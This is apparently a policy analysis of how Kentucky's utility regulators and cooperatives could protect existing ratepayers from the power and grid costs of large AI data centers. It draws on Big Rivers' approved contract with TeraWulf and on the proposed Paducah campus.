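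The amounts could be large because new gas power will probably cost more than market power. Suppose repaying investors takes 10% of a $7.3 billion plant's cost each year, or $730 million. If the plant ran at 85% of its maximum output and gas cost $4.60 per million Btu, its electricity would cost about $78 a megawatt-hour. TeraWulf expects a 6% sales tax on roughly 4.2 TWh of electricity at its Hancock County site to raise $14 million a year, which implies a price of about $55 a megawatt-hour, including delivery.

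A campus that paid for its own generation could pay over 40% more than a neighbor buying from the market. Brookfield may accept that for a secure supply, but it would also have a reason to renegotiate whenever market power was cheap. The contract for the plant's output would resolve most of this uncertainty if it identified the buyer and showed whether the buyer's obligations outlasted the campus's.

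### Big Rivers' agreement with TeraWulf

The nearest precedent is the contract that Big Rivers signed on 20 March 2026 with Kenergy (another of its member cooperatives) and TeraWulf's subsidiary Justified DataPower. It covers the 482 MW data center in Hancock County, which the AI developer Anthropic has leased for 20 years.

Big Rivers will supply the site with energy and capacity bought from MISO, not with power from its own plants. It will charge TeraWulf exactly what it pays, using a separate MISO account to keep the bills apart. TeraWulf can also ask for other supply arrangements, and a similar clause at Paducah could allow for NextEra's plant.

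The table shows the usual protections for utilities with very large customers and the form each takes in this contract. The terms come from the contract, which TeraWulf (2026) attached to its energy plan for the state, and from Big Rivers Electric Corporation's covering letter, *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026).

| Protection | What it guards against | TeraWulf's terms |
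|---|---|---|
| Separate rate | Other customers sharing the cost of its power | Market costs passed through, plus fixed charges called adders |
| Minimum payment | The customer using less than it reserved | Payment for 482 MW for the first six years |
| Collateral | Unpaid bills | Twice the highest expected monthly bill, plus a year's capacity costs unless prepaid |
| Emergency billing | A sudden jump in market prices | Daily invoices, due the next business day, once debts exceed the collateral |
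| Deposit for upgrades | Equipment built for one customer | Estimated cost in advance, later adjusted to the actual cost |
| Curtailment | Blackouts for other customers | Cuts before homes and farms in the most severe MISO emergency |
| Exit fee | Costs left behind by an early departure | None listed in Big Rivers' letter |

The curtailment term is a little weaker than TeraWulf suggests. In its energy plan, the company says it "must" reduce its load before any rural customer loses power. Under the contract, Big Rivers "may" cut TeraWulf before other customers, but only after those who already accept interruptions in return for lower rates. The contract does not require Big Rivers to use that right, though it would have strong reason to.

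Existing customers should also gain something. At full load, TeraWulf will pay Big Rivers more than $15 million a year in adders and more than $10 million a year for transmission. It will also pay Kenergy more than $1 million a year. Once Big Rivers' earnings pass a set level, 60% of the excess pays down old debts to the utility and 40% goes back to members as bill credits. If the whole $15 million counted as excess, the credits would total $6 million a year, an average of about $50 for each of the 120,000 accounts.

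### The Attorney General's questions and the outcome

Big Rivers filed the agreement with the Public Service Commission on 14 April. In an Order (2026) of 12 May, the commission opened an investigation and suspended the contract for up to five months. Kentucky's Attorney General, whose office represents consumers in utility cases, joined the investigation two days later and sent 14 questions on 28 May.

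Several questions in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026) would apply just as well to Paducah. The office asked who would pay for upgrades, how much of the investment TeraWulf could move elsewhere, and whether construction might never be finished. It also questioned the six-year minimum. Big Rivers had cited a clause about changing the contract's maximum demand after year six, and the office asked where the contract set a 482 MW minimum before then.

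Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026) is less thorough on the economics than on the contract terms. The Attorney General asked for a study of what the new customer would cost to serve, and Big Rivers answered that such a study "would result in marginal cost of $0" because TeraWulf would pay for everything. Big Rivers had modeled seven sample bills using past capacity prices and various energy prices. These help set the collateral, but they cannot show whether 482 MW of new demand would raise prices for anyone else.

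On 17 June the Attorney General's office gave notice that it would ask no more questions and offer no testimony. Local residents spoke at a public meeting on 27 July, and the next day the parties asked for a decision without a formal hearing. According to the docket, the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *View Case Filings for: 2026-00115* (2026), the commission approved the contract on 21 August, a little over four months after Big Rivers filed it. The parties will also need the commission's approval for any later amendment.

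*State utility regulator approves contract for hyperscale data center in Hancock County* (Niemeyer, 2026) reports that the commission found the contract would protect ratepayers if TeraWulf used "substantially less" power than expected. The commission also counted jobs and tax revenue as reasons to approve the contract, though it noted that the tax revenue was "not guaranteed".

TeraWulf's contract is encouraging for Paducah's neighbors because the same wholesale supplier has already negotiated careful terms with a data center. But TeraWulf is moving into a site with a working 482 MW connection, and nobody is building a power plant for it. The contract therefore hardly had to cover new power plants and grid upgrades, which are the two largest costs at Paducah.

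### If the campus shrinks or closes

Big Rivers' members are still paying off costs from the departure of two aluminum smelters more than a decade ago, and part of TeraWulf's money will go toward those costs. The cooperatives say they have learned to put the risk of losing a large customer on that customer. Don Gulley of Big Rivers told Arnold that the first of its three principles for data centers is to protect "our member consumers".

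TeraWulf's collateral of two average monthly bills, roughly $40 million, suits a customer whose power is bought on the market. If TeraWulf stopped paying, Big Rivers would stop buying power for it and would need to recover only the cost of the last few weeks of energy and the rest of the year's capacity. The same formula would require about $145 million at Paducah if the campus used its full 1.8 GW at the same price.

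That collateral would be far too small to back a long-term contract for the gas plant. Suppose Big Rivers had agreed to buy the $7.3 billion plant's entire output and the campus closed. If Big Rivers could resell the power for $55 a megawatt-hour, it would earn about $380 million a year after paying for fuel, but it would owe $730 million a year in fixed payments. The $350 million shortfall would come to about $2,900 a year for each account on its system. The collateral would cover the shortfall for five months.

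This is a worst case, and the cooperative would be reckless to sign such a contract without a strong guarantee. An exit fee equal to the unpaid cost of the plant would remove most of the risk. A minimum payment would do the same if it lasted as long as the plant contract, probably 20 years or more, rather than TeraWulf's six. Alternatively, NextEra could take the risk itself by agreeing that Big Rivers would stop paying it once the campus stopped buying power.

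Even the richest technology companies may resist such terms. In May 2026, Wisconsin's regulator told the utility We Energies to require strict collateral from AI data centers, according to Clean Wisconsin (2026), an environmental group that took part in the case. Oracle then asked to post only a fraction of the required amount, according to the campaign group Evergreen Action. Both groups favor strict rules, but the dispute shows that a customer's wealth does little to protect a utility unless the customer has pledged some of it as collateral.

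Minnesota's consumer advocates have been cautious about relying on fees alone. *Comments of the Office of the Attorney General* (2025) called the minimum payments and exit fees proposed by the utility Xcel "potentially helpful". State lawmakers had set the broader test that rates for very large customers should recover "all costs attributable" to them.

The risk to existing customers also depends on which company signs the contract. TeraWulf signed through a limited liability company, and Brookfield would probably do the same. If Brookfield's limited liability company failed, its creditors could not normally pursue Brookfield's other assets. A guarantee from Brookfield, or from a tenant with a strong credit rating, would be a better sign that existing customers are protected than the size of either company.

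### Paying for grid upgrades

The partners say the campus will pay for the new infrastructure it needs. The deposit in TeraWulf's contract is a workable way to make the campus pay for equipment that Big Rivers builds. Under MISO's rules, the developer pays for most or all of the upgrades needed to connect NextEra's plant and batteries.

The cost of grid upgrades farther from the site is harder to assign. An attorney with an environmental legal group told the commission that other ratepayers might have to pay regional transmission costs caused by TeraWulf's data center. MISO normally charges the cost of a line needed for local reliability to all customers in the local transmission zone, and it spreads the cost of certain large regional lines across many states.

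Suppose MISO assigned a $500 million line for the Paducah campus to Big Rivers' zone and divided the cost in proportion to peak demand. If peak demand were 0.9 GW for existing members, 0.482 GW for TeraWulf and 1.8 GW for the campus, the members would pay about 28%, or $140 million. The campus would also pay part of the cost of the existing network, so members might still pay less overall while it stayed open. If it closed, they would have to pay a much larger share of the new line's cost.

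A deposit covering the whole line would avoid this. To judge whether the promise holds, the commission would need the grid study for the campus, with a list showing the cost of every upgrade and who pays for it, including any work on TVA's or Kentucky Utilities' lines. The partners cite the cooperatives' usual practice of setting rates by the cost of service as a protection, but that protection depends on the list being complete and accurate.

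### Surplus power and regional prices

The partners say the project's surplus will "create downward pressure on energy costs over time". Extra supply tends to lower market prices because MISO can leave its most expensive plants off. But the gas plant would produce at most 0.2 GW more than the campus uses at full load, a tiny amount in a region whose summer peak exceeds 120 GW.

Before the gas plant opens, the campus would raise energy prices because it would add demand without a new source of energy. The batteries could still help hold down prices at peak hours and in the capacity auction.

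Passing market costs through to the campus would not protect other buyers from price increases caused by its demand. If that demand raised the auction price by $10 per megawatt-day for a full year, a utility buying 1,000 MW in the auction would pay an extra $3.65 million. The campus would pay the higher price only on its own purchases.

Big Rivers' members have some protection because the cooperative also sells its own plants' output and capacity into the market, so it earns more when prices rise. Customers across the river in southern Illinois have less protection because their utility buys much of its capacity through the auction. The people most likely to pay for the campus's effect on prices may therefore live outside Kentucky, and Kentucky's regulator has no duty to protect them.

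A market simulation comparing MISO with and without the project for each year from 2028 would test the developers' claim, but they have not published one.

### Who bears the risk at LG&E and KU

In October 2025 the commission let LG&E and KU build their two new gas units, largely to serve data centers that had not yet signed up. Unlike NextEra at Paducah, the utilities can recover the cost, plus a regulated profit, from their customers.

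The commission accepted that new demand was reasonably likely, though not certain. Niemeyer (2025) reported in *LG&E and KU win approval to build gas-fired power* that the commission found it "troubling" that the utilities had not explained the probabilities they gave to different projects. Gary, who represented groups opposed to the plan, pointed out that data center developers often approach five or ten utilities about a single project.

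Stacy Sherwood, a consultant hired by the Sierra Club, estimated that if the utilities built the units and the data centers never came, the average residential bill would rise by $138.07 a year at LG&E and by $23.05 at KU.

Sierra Club's *Kentucky PSC Approves LG&E and KU's $3 Billion Plan* (2025) says the plan will pass $3 billion in costs to families and small businesses. That overstates their likely burden, because any data centers that arrive will pay part of the cost. According to Energy-Storage.news, Tony Curtis of the Metropolitan Housing Coalition made the narrower objection that the data centers "should bear the risk" because the utilities would not need the units without them.

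As safeguards, the commission opened a separate case to monitor one of the units and said it expected the utilities not to build if demand failed to appear and cheaper options existed. Existing customers must still cover any shortfall once construction is under way. At Paducah, they would have that obligation only if Big Rivers accepted it by contract.

### What the Public Service Commission can examine

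The Paducah agreement does not appear to have reached the commission by early December 2026. When it does, the commission can examine the rates, the length of the contract, the collateral and the order in which customers lose power in an emergency. If Big Rivers bought from NextEra, the commission can also examine whether that purchase was prudent. It can approve the agreement, approve it with conditions or reject it.

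The commission cannot set NextEra's wholesale price, which falls under federal authority, or the prices in MISO's market. It also has no control over Brookfield's rents and profits. The state's environmental regulators decide on air and water permits, although the commission required the company in the TeraWulf case to file its noise and air studies.

The cooperatives may have more bargaining power at Paducah than in Hancock County. Big Rivers told the Attorney General that it had negotiated with TeraWulf under a legal duty to serve customers in Kenergy's territory. The Paducah site apparently lies outside every supplier's territory, so Jackson Purchase may be free to refuse a bad contract.

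Governor Beshear's August order tells the commission to refuse rate increases that recover data center costs from other customers. Critics doubt that a governor can direct the commission this way. Beshear called the order "fully enforceable", according to Z93 Country's *Beshear defends executive order on data centers* (2026). Five days after he signed the order, the commission's staff asked TeraWulf for the energy plan it requires, and they will probably ask Brookfield for one too.

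A state law would be harder to challenge. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data centers* (HB 593, 2026), which failed, would have banned other customers' subsidies to data centers and made data centers prepay for utility investments. Data centers above 250 MW would have needed an identified source of power before getting service. The House passed the bill 90 to 8, but lawmakers removed its provisions from another bill on the last day of the session, according to WKU Public Radio's *Kentucky data center regulations stripped from bill as legislative session closes* (2026).

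A House committee added the exemption for Department of Energy sites to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 593*, according to the bill's legislative record. Even if the 2027 bill keeps that exemption, the commission could impose the same terms on Paducah under its general power to require fair rates, but it would not be required to.
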